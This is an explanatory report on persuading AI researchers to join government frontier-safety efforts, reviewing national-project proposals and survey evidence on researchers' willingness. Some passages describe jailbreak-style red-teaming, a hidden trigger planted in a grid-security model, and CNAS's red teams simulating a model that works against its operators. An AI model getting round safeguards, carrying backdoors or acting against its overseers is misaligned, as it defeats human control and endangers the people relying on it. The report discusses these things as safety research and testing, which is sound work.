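# Persuading AI researchers to treat frontier safety as national security: the proposals and the evidence on willingness

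## What is being asked of AI researchers, and how willingness can be measured

Since 2023, officials, think tanks and former employees of AI companies have proposed that governments take a far larger part in making advanced AI safe. The most ambitious proposals call for a national project, meaning a programme that a government leads or directs to develop or secure advanced AI. Proponents often compare it with the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs. All of the proposals require researchers, and most of those who could do the work have jobs outside government. Many proponents try to win them over by arguing that AI is a matter of national security. The evidence on how researchers respond to this argument is patchy. Much of it comes from surveys between 2019 and 2021 that asked about defence work in general, not safety work.

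### The work and who does it

Frontier safety work is research and testing meant to keep the most capable AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting against their developers' intent. It includes alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend.

One task is testing models before release. Testers may get early access to a model, set it the successive steps of a cyberattack, and record how many it completes. Others test the model's safeguards, which is called red-teaming. They look for wordings that get the model to answer questions it should refuse, such as one about a dangerous pathogen, and report what they find to the developer. The Institute for Law & AI describes a harder job in *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a report on how the US government might call in outside experts during a crisis. In one scenario, the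 operators of a power grid suspect that a hostile state has planted a hidden trigger in the AI system that guards their network. Someone has to examine the model's internal workings and find the trigger while keeping the power on.

Most people with these skills work for AI companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, for universities, or for non-profit groups, and the government teams are small. Three public bodies matter most to what follows:

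- The US Department of Defense (DOD) runs the American armed forces and funds research. Since September 2025 it has also used the name Department of War, which Congress had not yet made official in late October 2026, according to Defence24's *Trouble at the US Department of War. Are Trump's plans falling apart?* (2026).
- The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, studies and tests advanced AI for the British government with a technical staff of more than 100.
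- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), successor to the US AI Safety Institute, tests commercial models for national-security risks. Its parent agency, NIST, now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

### One job, two appeals

National-security framing presents AI work as a duty to protect one country from adversaries, attack or the loss of its technological lead. Civilisational framing presents the work as protecting humanity as a whole, whichever country does it. Here are two invented advertisements for the same post, a tester on a US government safety team. The first uses the national-security framing:

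> America's adversaries want AI that can break into our power grid and help them build biological weapons. We have to stay ahead of them. You will test the most capable AI models before release, look for ways they could cause serious harm, and report what you find to the government. Your country needs your skill.

The second uses the civilisational framing:

> Companies in several countries are building AI that nobody yet knows how to control reliably. A failure would affect people in other countries too, so everyone has a stake in whether this AI can be controlled. You will test the most capable AI models before release, look for ways they could cause serious harm, and report what you find to the government.

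The duties are identical, word for word. What changes is the threat and the people under threat.

Governments use both framings. On its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the US government declares that America is in a race for "Super Intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI, and intends to win it. The British government used both framings within six weeks. When it announced another £120 million for UK AISI in October 2026, its AI minister spoke of Britain's need to protect its people and shape its own future (AFP, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). At the end of November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham urged nations to unite behind the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

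Recruiters can also attract researchers without relying on either framing. In the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, an open call for red-team researchers, the main attraction is influence: direct lines to the prime minister's office and the chance to shape both AI development and government action. Someone who answers that call may care little about either framing.

### Three conditions for a yes

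An appeal succeeds only if the researcher believes the danger is real, trusts the government to handle it, and accepts the conditions of the work.

Researchers have to believe in the specific danger that the appeal names. A researcher may worry about AI systems escaping human control but think the talk of a race with China is overblown, and the first advertisement above would not persuade that person. Another may have the opposite worries. Researchers can also know the facts and still doubt the danger. UK AISI said in a letter that Burnham cited to Parliament that it believed AI capabilities could outrun the ability to oversee them, but that it remained highly uncertain, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

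Trust in the government is separate from belief in the danger, because a researcher who is convinced of the danger can work on it at a company or non-profit instead. For example, CAISI's remit, as listed on NIST's page, includes testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, which most safety researchers would presumably welcome. It also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and ensuring US dominance of international standards. A researcher might want to help with the testing but not with these other aims.

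The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026), added that CAISI had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The last point comes from two unnamed former officials. Some people thought the arrangement could help the centre, since closeness to the president might bring it prominence and money. But Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argued that the administration was framing model safety as a national-security matter that needs executive discretion and secrecy. If researchers agree with him, the national-security framing that officials hope will attract them could also lower their trust.

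The conditions of work cover pay, location, citizenship rules, what happens to a researcher's company shares, and whether the researcher may publish. Some posts also require a security clearance, which is official permission to see classified information. Getting one involves a background investigation that can take months. Many safety posts require less. At the UK's AI Security Institute, vetting varies by role and some roles need none, according to its careers page.

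Each condition has to be judged on different evidence. Studies of which risk arguments persuade researchers are evidence about belief in the danger. Employee letters, resignations and some survey questions about military work reveal more about trust. Recruitment records are the best evidence about working conditions, though they also reflect belief and trust. A finding about one condition does not carry over to the others, since an argument could convince researchers that AI is dangerous without leading any of them to take a government job.

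### Four requests that people confuse

"Will AI researchers help with national security?" can mean at least four things.

1. Agree that AI matters to security. This asks for an opinion. It commits nobody to anything.
2. Accept defence money. A university group might take a DOD grant for basic research, publish the results and never see a weapon, although some researchers object to the funder whatever the project.
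3. Work on a weapon, or on a system that helps to select targets for one. Here the objection may be to killing, or to leaving a machine to decide.
4. Join a government safety team. In March 2026, as Smith (2026) reported in *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*, CAISI invited AI experts to express interest in working there.

Agreeing to one request is weak evidence that a researcher would agree to another. A pacifist could refuse the second and third requests and happily test models for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). An engineer who builds missile-defence software may think AI catastrophe far-fetched and see no point in a safety team. Nor does working for AISI or CAISI mean working for a defence ministry, since AISI belongs to the Cabinet Office and CAISI to the US Commerce Department.

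The older surveys mostly concern the second and third requests. In 2019 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, asked AI professionals about working on DOD projects. In 2021 RAND, a research organisation that does much work for the US government, asked software engineers how they felt about military uses of AI. Both surveys predate UK AISI, which dates from 2023, and CAISI, which dates from 2025, so neither asked about joining them. Predicting recruitment to such teams from these results requires a large extrapolation, because a safety post lacks the feature of defence work that many objectors dislike most.

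### What each kind of evidence can show

Surveys are the only one of these sources that can, in principle, describe researchers in general, including those who don't speak publicly. They measure attitudes or stated willingness (what people say they would do), not what people have done. Surveys also differ in what they ask. RAND asked whether respondents were comfortable with an application of AI, and a person can be comfortable with the army using a logistics program without wanting to write one. CSET asked about willingness to work on projects, which is closer to a decision. In its own comparison of the two surveys, CSET describes its question as an assessment of behaviour. This is an overstatement, because no respondent had an offer in hand, a salary to give up or a family to move, and people often say yes to a hypothetical job that they would turn down if it were offered.

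A vignette experiment is a survey that randomly assigns respondents different versions of a described situation. Half might read the first advertisement above and half the second, and everyone then rates their interest in the job. Because assignment is random, a difference between the groups larger than chance would produce comes from the wording. This makes the method well suited to testing whether a framing works, but respondents fill in what the text leaves out. Someone who prefers the civilisational version may dislike appeals to patriotism, or may have guessed that the other job involves secrecy and a ban on publishing. A careful design therefore states the publication rule in both versions. Even then, the experiment measures only stated interest, which may differ from what respondents would do if offered the job.

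Petitions and open letters record actions people took, sometimes at risk to their careers, as when Google employees objected in 2018 to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The signature count is only a minimum for how many people were willing to object, because those who did not sign may have disagreed, feared their manager or never opened the email. Signatories also accept the text as a whole, so a letter that objects to both surveillance and autonomous weapons does not show which issue motivated them.

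Hiring records come closest to measuring the behaviour recruiters care about, because the people in them gave up other jobs. But the number of recruits depends on the employer's willingness as well as the researcher's. A team with no vacancies hires nobody, however many people want to join, and citizenship rules and slow paperwork remove willing candidates before they can be counted. Departures are ambiguous too. The Associated Press reported that CAISI's new director lost the job in April 2026, within days of starting, which hardly shows that the director was unwilling to do it.

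### Why a response rate of a few per cent matters

CSET's 2019 survey drew 164 responses, a response rate of 1.4 per cent, and RAND's drew 1,178, a rate of 1.1 per cent, by CSET's account. Rates this low leave both surveys open to non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ in their views from those who do not.

A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. Suppose 10,000 researchers receive a questionnaire, and 4,000 of them would be willing to take a certain job. If 2 per cent of the willing and 1 per cent of the unwilling reply, there will be 80 willing respondents and 60 unwilling ones. The response rate is 1.4 per cent, the same as CSET's, and 57 per cent of respondents are willing, compared with 40 per cent of all the researchers. If the willing were ten times as likely to reply as the unwilling, about 87 per cent of respondents would be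 willing at the same response rate.

A low response rate does not prove that a survey is wrong, since even 1 per cent gives an unbiased picture if willing and unwilling people reply at the same rate. But when the response rate is low, one group can be many times more likely to reply than the other. At a response rate of 70 per cent, with the same 4,000 willing researchers, the willing could be at most twice as likely to reply as the unwilling, because all of them would then have replied. At 1.4 per cent there is practically no limit on how much more likely they could be to reply.

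More replies would not help much. If both samples were random, the usual margin of error would be about plus or minus 8 percentage points for CSET's 164 responses and about 3 for RAND's 1,178, but those margins cover only chance differences in who was sampled. Survey teams can compare respondents with the full list on known traits, such as employer or seniority, and give more weight to groups that replied less often. Weighting does not correct the bias if two engineers at the same firm, of the same age and rank, differ in how they feel about the military and therefore in whether they open the email.

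Nobody can say with confidence which way the bias runs. People who dislike defence work may delete the invitation, or may reply to register their dislike. Comparisons within a survey are more reliable than its totals. In CSET's survey, for example, the same respondents were more comfortable with disaster relief than with battlefield projects. If enthusiasts were overrepresented, both figures would be too high, but the gap between them might be roughly the same. Recruiters most want to know what share of all researchers would say yes, which is also the figure that is hardest to establish with a response rate near 1 per cent.

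## Proposals for a national effort and the case they put to researchers

Researchers' willingness to join a national effort depends partly on what the government asks them to work on. The proposals published since 2023 have two aims. One is to beat China to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, or to superintelligence, which would far exceed them. The other is to make such systems safe. Nearly every author wants both, so a proposal's title is a poor guide to what it would do. For example, one programme with "safety" in its name would deliberately build models that may be more dangerous than any company's.

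The aims of winning and of safety conflict under pressure. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives an example in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). Safety measurements on a new model are ambiguous, and delaying the next training run by three months would give developers more confidence. Then intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. A programme set up to win has a strong reason to keep training, and a researcher who joined for safety would want to know in advance who decides whether to delay.

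### Building it first

Aschenbrenner predicted in June 2024 that the US government would be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought AI companies, cloud providers and the government might form a joint venture through defence contracts, much as the DOD works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and he did not expect outright nationalisation. In that case, the companies would agree to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his). A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, where they would keep building the most capable models and would also have to find ways to control them. He expected extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work inside a facility secured for classified information, and "reduced freedom to leave".

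He argues for government control because he thinks private companies cannot keep out Chinese spies. He also expects AI to be the most powerful weapon in the world, and thinks no chief executive should command it. In his view, competing start-ups will cut corners on safety, and regulation will be too slow for a period when the situation changes every week. He is confident that start-ups would do worse than a government, but not that a government would do well.

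The idea soon reached Washington. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. The recommendation dealt with money and procurement, through long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies and top priority for AI in defence supply. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, made a similar case in its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*, which proposed "moonshot" programmes to win the AGI competition with China.

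Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises on AI and national security, worked out the practical problems in more detail than anyone else. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) drew on a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including researchers at leading AI companies, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. Under their plan, the United States would slow China's progress and protect its own laboratories from theft before pushing ahead with superintelligence, because any advance in a badly guarded laboratory might reach China before it reached the American government. The Department of Energy would probably oversee the project, but companies would run it day to day because most of the specialists doubted that the government could.

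Some researchers in this project would build models, and others would work on control, with their own budget for staff and computing power. At least one full-time expert would report risks directly to the leadership and have some authority over development. Harris and Harris also want legal protection for researchers whose assessments contradict those of their executives. These specific provisions are much better for a safety researcher than a vague promise that safety matters.

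Under the proposal, the project would conduct offensive operations against rival AI programmes from its first day. Someone hired to study whether a model can deceive its operators would therefore work in an organisation that sabotages foreign laboratories. A civilian testing team such as CAISI gives researchers who object to offensive work an alternative, but this project would not keep safety research separate from that work.

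### Making it safe

The earliest of the major proposals was about safety. Samuel Hammond published it in May 2023 as the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). The government would compel the leading companies to disclose their plans in confidence, agree on safety rules and work together on alignment. It would sort research into three tiers:

- Work that uses or extends existing models would carry on as before.
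- Companies building somewhat more powerful models would disclose their plans, accept outside audits and keep the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) to themselves.
- The riskiest training would take place only in government data centres with no connection to outside networks.

Company researchers would do this riskiest work under official supervision. Academics and other outsiders would get access to large models to study their internal workings, a field called interpretability. Hammond thought interpretability needed labour as well as ideas, and described part of the scheme as a jobs programme for it. He also wanted researchers to deliberately train models to behave badly, so they could learn what failure looks like before it happens by accident.

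Hammond wanted the government to build models far beyond what was then commercially worthwhile, including some it had reason to think dangerous. At the time, the highest estimate for training GPT-4 was $200 million, while the Manhattan Project had cost about $24 billion in 2023 dollars, so a few billion could let the government study models well ahead of commercial ones. He accepted that this might accidentally produce a superintelligence and preferred that it happen under guard. A researcher who thinks nobody could contain such a system would see this safety project as more dangerous than the companies it supervises.

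The most recent proposal is much smaller in scale. In *Off Target* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu address the problem of deploying AI that the armed forces and intelligence agencies cannot rely on. They distinguish misalignment from ordinary unreliability using an experiment on a game-playing agent. During training, the coin that the agent had to reach was always at the right-hand end of the course. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand end. It had learned to go right rather than to reach the coin, and nothing in training had exposed the difference. Making the agent more capable would not have fixed this, and a targeting system that has learned to pick the wrong targets becomes more dangerous as it gets better at finding them.

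CNAS's recommendations would create several kinds of work. Agencies would hire people who understand alignment. Red teams would act as a model working against its operators, with the email and code access such a model might have, to test whether the safeguards caught them. Federal research agencies would pay for alignment research that companies neglect. The government would also give experts security clearances in advance and contract with their employers to keep them on standby for a crisis.

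One passage relevant to anyone thinking of applying contrasts developers' usual work, which has mostly aimed to make models helpful, honest and harmless, with national-security work, which sometimes calls for secrecy, deception and force. A model for national-security work would have to do these things when authorised and at no other time. This is an alignment problem in the strict sense, and a harder one than usual. But a researcher willing to look for hidden deception in a model might refuse to help build one that deceives when authorised.

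AE Studio, a technology company that does alignment research, presents alignment as a competitive advantage. Its chief executive, Judd Rosenblatt, wrote *Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI* (2025) after the US vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that the subject should be AI opportunity, not AI safety. Rosenblatt wanted to convince Washington that safety does not hold back progress. His best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers developed it as an alignment technique, and companies adopted it because it made better products. He proposed grants, computing credits and preferential contracts for companies that use the best alignment methods, along with government money for unconventional research.

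In a newspaper column, Rosenblatt also backed the commission's call for a Manhattan Project, provided that it gave priority to alignment as well as capabilities. By July 2026, AE Studio was saying that winning the AI race and making AI safe "are the same problem", according to the summary of a *Wall Street Journal* article on its *Media & writing* page.

Some alignment research does improve performance. Rosenblatt lists ten studies in which techniques related to alignment did so, for example by having one model criticise another's answers or by checking each step of a calculation. These studies show that such methods can produce more accurate or useful answers, but not what a programme should do when a model might be unsafe and only a delay would settle it. Researchers might then still have to ask which aim comes first. Companies would also presumably pay for alignment research that gave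 them better products, so the case for public money is strongest where the research isn't profitable, at least not soon. AE Studio is the kind of company that would receive the money.

The US government has begun work along the second line. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) runs a programme called AI Forge with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. DARPA (2026) says it brings universities, frontier AI companies and defence and security officials together to work on problems that private industry neglects because they bring no immediate profit. AE Studio has used DARPA money to offer six alignment researchers a team of engineers for two weeks each, to test ideas that might otherwise go untested. Each researcher would spend about four hours on the work and receive $1,000. This is a small request, which a researcher could accept without leaving a job, moving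 house or deciding what to think of a national project.

Two proposals from the spring of 2025 rejected the Manhattan Project as a model but kept national security as a goal. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, preferred the Apollo programme, which was public and led by civilians. Matt Chessen is a former US diplomat, and Craig Martell was the US Department of Defense's first chief digital and AI officer. They say the Manhattan and Apollo programmes each cost about 0.4 per cent of US economic output a year, equivalent to $100 billion today. Their version would spend the money on energy, data, education and useful civilian applications, as well as on safety and security research and technical approaches that companies ignore. Researchers could do much of this work in the open.

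*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on deterrence. Any state that tried to gain a commanding lead in AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, first by spying and cyberattack and, as a last resort, by striking its data centres. The paper calls on governments to make that threat explicit, keep dangerous AI from terrorists, and compete by ordinary economic and military means. This plan does not require moving several hundred researchers to a secret site.

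### Whom the authors are trying to persuade

Only Aschenbrenner addresses researchers as people who will have to choose whether to join, and he does so only at the end. He writes that those who get the call will have a "duty to serve the free world—and all of humanity", which combines the national-security framing with the civilisational one. He adds that it would be the most important thing they ever did, and that life at the secure site would not be so bad, since they would be among the same small circle of people who already work and spend their weekends together in San Francisco. His only mention of pay is to call today's researchers overpaid.

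His evidence that the appeal would work is thin. He had raised the idea with friends in San Francisco, and most agreed, once they had considered it, that a government project seemed obvious. But they were agreeing with a forecast, and someone can be sure that the government will take over and still plan to resign when it does.

Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim describes what will happen, whether anyone likes it or not. Presenting the project as inevitable is also a way of persuading people to join, since refusing would seem pointless. But he leaves out his readers' power to change the outcome. If most of the few hundred people the project depends on refused to join, it would not happen as he describes. And if enough officials and researchers come to believe that a race is certain, they may start to act as though it had begun.

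Harris and Harris mostly predict that researchers would be willing to take part, and do less to persuade them. They concede that researchers used to central San Francisco may not want to live somewhere remote under close surveillance. But they write that many see their work as a calling, and they suspect that many of the best would put up with the inconvenience "rather than be left behind". Their conversations with researchers gave some support for this. When Jeremie Harris visited one company, a researcher took him aside and urged him to recommend nationalising frontier research, and others were saying the same. Many technical researchers also wanted to share their concerns with the government, but their companies did not let them.

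These conversations show that some insiders wanted the government far more involved, but not how many. The authors had spent four years building a network of contacts, and people who seek out investigators to complain about their employer's security are not typical employees. The authors also don't report how many of their interviewees would take a job in the project. The argument from a calling works better for some researchers than for others. Researchers who want to build superintelligence would hate to be left behind, but those whose ambition is to prevent a catastrophe might prefer it, unless the project could be trusted to stop.

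The remaining authors mostly take researchers' consent for granted. Hammond would compel companies to take part and does not discuss what happens if their employees object. He does recognise that independent alignment groups would need a large say in research priorities, and he suggests they might even run the programme, which is the closest he comes to making researchers an offer. The commission would reach researchers through their employers' contracts, and CNAS would do so through standby agreements. Chessen and Martell are concerned with public trust. Their model could in time increase the supply of researchers, as Apollo did through scholarships, one of which paid for Martell's mother's mathematics degree. But a student who starts a four-year degree in late 2026 will finish in 2030, by which time Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to have arrived.

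Rosenblatt also addresses officials in Washington, where AE Studio takes its case that alignment is "a national asset" to Congress, the White House and defence agencies. An argument that persuades officials may repel researchers. AE Studio tells officials that alignment will let them use AI where they do not yet dare to, but a researcher opposed to war might conclude from this that alignment research helps the armed forces deploy more dangerous systems sooner.

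People usually reply that armed forces will build these systems anyway, and that a boycott by alignment researchers would only make the systems less reliable. This is a serious point, especially for basic research with published results. But it assumes that the military would deploy the same systems without the researchers' help. CNAS gives a reason to doubt this with its central argument, that trust will increasingly limit what the armed forces can do with AI. If so, research that earns their trust will make accidents rarer but deployment wider, and researchers have to decide whether the safety gain justifies the wider use. The DOD's own position points towards wide deployment. In its AI strategy of January 2026, which CNAS quotes, the department wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

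### What the Manhattan Project shows about recruitment

Aschenbrenner uses the history of the atomic bomb mainly to show how slowly governments react. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, saw the possibility of a bomb early and drafted the letter that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. The official committee that followed gave Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research, after months of waiting. In his account, scientists persuaded the government, and the full effort began in December 1941, once enough of them believed that a bomb was possible.

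The state then had to recruit scientists, and here the comparison is weaker. The senior physicists knew what they were building and why. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938, and the physicists feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. Several of the leading figures had fled fascist Europe and already understood the danger. Less senior recruits often learned the purpose only after agreeing to come, and most workers at the huge plants that made the bomb's fuel found out when the news of Hiroshima broke.

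An AI project would begin with few of these advantages. The United States is not fighting a declared war with China, and researchers disagree about how close the danger is and where it comes from. They know what they would be asked to build, and their employers pay them very well to build it in San Francisco. Wartime physicists gave up academic salaries and expected to go home when the war ended, but no one can tell AI researchers when the emergency would be over.

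By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near building a bomb, and Germany surrendered in May 1945. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, had joined the project because he feared a German one. When he learned that Germany would not build one, he asked to leave, and he left before the end of 1944. Historians generally count him as the only scientist who left the project for this reason.

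Almost all of Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos stayed after the reason that brought them there had vanished. He later wrote that the most common reason for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others worried about their careers. Researchers who plan to join a national AI project and resign if it goes wrong should find this discouraging.

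The Manhattan Project's scientists were not necessarily content with whatever the government chose to do. On 12 July 1945 Farrington Daniels, director of the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, polled 150 of its scientists on how the United States should use the bomb against Japan. He and Arthur Compton, who oversaw the laboratory's work, published the results in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1948.

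| Option, in shortened form | Scientists | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the US with Japanese observers, then a chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold it from military use | 16 | 11% |
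| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Of the 150, 108 (72 per cent) wanted some kind of demonstration and a further chance for Japan to surrender before full use. Only 19 wanted to rule out military use. The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", could mean either exploding the bomb over an empty area or dropping it on a military target, so a scientist who chose it might have approved of Hiroshima or been appalled by it.

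The poll is still useful because it shows that the 150 respondents, who had all worked on the bomb, disagreed about what it was for. It did not cover whether they regretted joining or would join again, and it left out Los Alamos, where scientists were preparing the first test, four days away. The Chicago laboratory had finished most of its part, so its staff had more time to think. A government that recruits AI researchers for one purpose should expect similar disagreements if the purpose changes, and secrecy would make them harder for outsiders to see.

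### Does the framing feed a race?

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make the most direct case against a national project in *The Manhattan Trap*. They accept, for the sake of argument, its supporters' assumptions that superintelligence would give whoever controlled it a decisive military advantage and that governments act rationally on that belief. China would then have every reason, they argue, to take drastic action before the United States finishes. The assumptions used to justify the race therefore also imply that it is extremely dangerous. It would raise the risk of war and of losing control of the AI, and even winning could concentrate so much power in a few hands that liberal democracy would not survive.

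Much of Katzke and Futerman's case depends on their view that superintelligence presents the two countries with a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing whatever the other does.

Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose a government assigns a value of 4 to both countries holding back, 3 to racing alone, 2 to both racing and 1 to holding back alone. If it thinks the other side will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is more than one half. If racing alone is instead worth 4 and mutual restraint 3, racing is better at every value of *p*, so building trust would not change the government's choice.

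If the trust dilemma describes the situation correctly, publicly announcing a Manhattan Project does harm before anyone has trained a model, because it lowers the other side's estimate of *p*. Recruiting researchers with talk of beating China would have the same effect on a smaller scale.

Harris and Harris reply that trust does not exist. They report that no national-security professional they spoke to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously, and point out that Russia violated a treaty on medium-range missiles for years. An agreement would need verification technology that is still years away, such as tamper-proof monitoring built into AI chips. These points are compatible with a trust dilemma in which *p* is low, and they are a reason to develop the monitoring quickly, which Harris and Harris also recommend.

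They answer the charge of provocation by saying that China is already spying on American laboratories and investing heavily, and that a private company close to superintelligence would alarm Beijing as much as a government would. They may be right about the spying, but the rest is less convincing because their own project includes offensive operations. They also accept that the project would use too much energy to be hidden and that China would try to disrupt it. Hendrycks and his co-authors had objected a month earlier that pursuing a project openly aimed at dominance means assuming rivals will do nothing, when they would have every incentive to sabotage it.

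Chessen and Martell add that the United States might lose a race to advanced AI, which needs enormous amounts of electricity, because China was expanding its power generation five times as fast as the United States. They also think it is a mistake to treat AI as a single decisive weapon. AI has so many uses, they argue, that the country that applies it most widely will gain more than the country that develops it first.

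These objections matter for recruitment whether or not they are correct. A researcher who thinks the race itself is the main danger will see an appeal to win it as a reason not to join.

### Why the state might slow things down

The opposite case begins with competition inside the United States, where a company that pauses for safety loses ground to rivals, some of which may be only weeks behind. Aschenbrenner argues that a single project could "spend some of our lead" on solving safety problems. Suppose American companies are two months apart and the best of them is twelve months ahead of China. One company acting alone can pause for two months before a domestic rival overtakes it, while a merged project could in principle pause for almost twelve.

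A country can use its lead to go slowly only if the lead is real. A model's weights are computer files, and a country that steals them catches up without doing the research. Harris and Harris think it almost certain that China has penetrated every leading American laboratory. If they are right, the United States has no lead to use, and it needs security whether it goes slowly or fast. Companies have trouble providing security strong enough to keep China out because it costs money, slows research and requires intelligence that only governments have.

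A government could also decide not to go ahead. Harris and Harris suggest that major training decisions should require approval from several leaders, each responsible for a different risk, including loss of control. Better intelligence about Chinese progress could let the United States choose not to build superintelligence if it seemed uncontrollable and China was not close to building it. Hammond hoped that bringing the companies together would restrain the race between them. Aschenbrenner emphasizes winning, but he also wants to offer other countries a share of the benefits if they give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety commitments.

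So a researcher can support a national project because they worry about the race. It is less certain that such a project would slow down. It could pause, but a government that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars to beat China might choose not to. That depends on who has the authority to stop a training run and what happens to them if they do. A recruiter who could explain this precisely would have a better argument to offer safety researchers than any appeal to patriotism.

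### Who could join, and who could leave

The security measures that make a pause possible would also exclude many of the people the work needs. A senior researcher at a leading American company told Harris and Harris that "well over 50%" of researchers at such companies were foreign-born and that a fairly high share of employees were Chinese nationals. This is one person's estimate, and many foreign-born researchers have become American citizens, but the number who could not easily get a clearance must still be large.

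As a rough illustration with made-up figures, suppose a project wants 300 particular researchers, 110 of whom are not citizens. If it takes only citizens, 190 remain, and if 60 per cent of them are willing, it gets 114 people, or 38 per cent of those it wanted. In this example, the project would gain more by admitting non-citizens, which would add 66 people at the same rate of willingness, than by raising willingness among citizens to 80 per cent, which would add 38.

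Harris and Harris recognize this problem. They call Chinese researchers invaluable and want to expand a scheme that gives foreign staff at US national laboratories limited access to classified work. They would also replace the ordinary clearance process with faster private checks, after security professionals told them it was slow and missed useful information. Ordinary hiring rules and reserve schemes also raise problems, but these would be most severe for a secret national project.

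The checks could put off even researchers who would pass them. The two authors want detailed questions about relatives and past travel, continuous monitoring of communications, and inspection of personal phones and laptops. They also report, relying largely on unnamed officials, that Chinese intelligence pressures people of Chinese descent abroad, including some American citizens, through their families. A researcher with parents in Shanghai might reasonably expect colleagues to suspect them. The national-security framing makes this worse because it casts their country of birth as the enemy, while a civilisational appeal doesn't require them to take sides against it.

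Existing staff could also quit if the government took over their company. The government can acquire shares, computers and model weights, but much of the value is in what researchers know. People interviewed by Harris and Harris estimated that an expert could explain some of the most valuable techniques to another expert in ten minutes. American law gives the government limited power to make such people stay. The Defense Production Act, for instance, lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other business, but it excludes employment contracts. Aschenbrenner's "reduced freedom to leave" would presumably have to rest on agreements that staff signed, with secrecy rules to limit what they did after leaving.

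Supporters of a project can answer that if the leading American companies had merged and the government restricted the riskiest research outside the project, researchers who wanted to stay at the frontier would have to stay in the project or emigrate. Some would stop working on frontier AI altogether, and many of them could afford to. Most would probably stay, judging by Los Alamos, though the scientists there could look forward to the end of a war.

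The researchers' bargaining power may not last. In a footnote about the danger of chief executives seizing power, Aschenbrenner remarks that the executives would not need their employees' cooperation, because AI would by then have automated most of the employees' work. A government would not need the researchers' cooperation either, for the same reason.

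## The 2020 CSET survey on working for the Department of Defense

In 2020, three years before the first of these proposals, CSET researchers asked people with AI skills at American companies how they felt about working on DOD-funded projects. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), in *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*, concluded that the employees who had protested against such work were not typical. Their protests, above all the one at Google over Project Maven, had given the impression that the industry wanted nothing to do with the Pentagon. The title quotes two respondents, one on the best reason to take DOD work and the other on the best reason to refuse it.

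The survey did not cover safety work, but the researchers asked whether a greater foreign threat would make people more willing to do defence work, which is close to the appeal many proposals now make. They also ran an experiment on which kinds of defence work people would accept.

### Who answered

Aiken and colleagues searched LinkedIn for profiles that listed at least one of seven skills, such as machine learning or computer vision, in the six US metropolitan areas with the most AI-skilled workers. Within those areas, they picked the companies with the highest concentration of such workers in each of three size brackets and drew names at random. They emailed about 4,000 people between March and May 2020 and got 160 responses, a rate of 4 per cent.

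The survey identified AI professionals by the skills listed on their LinkedIn profiles, which is a loose test. In the pilot surveys, only 81 per cent of respondents said their job involved AI research or development. Most respondents were engineers, applied researchers or data analysts, and 62 per cent worked for companies with more than 10,000 employees. The sample does not represent safety researchers as a group, though a few respondents may have gone on to frontier safety work.

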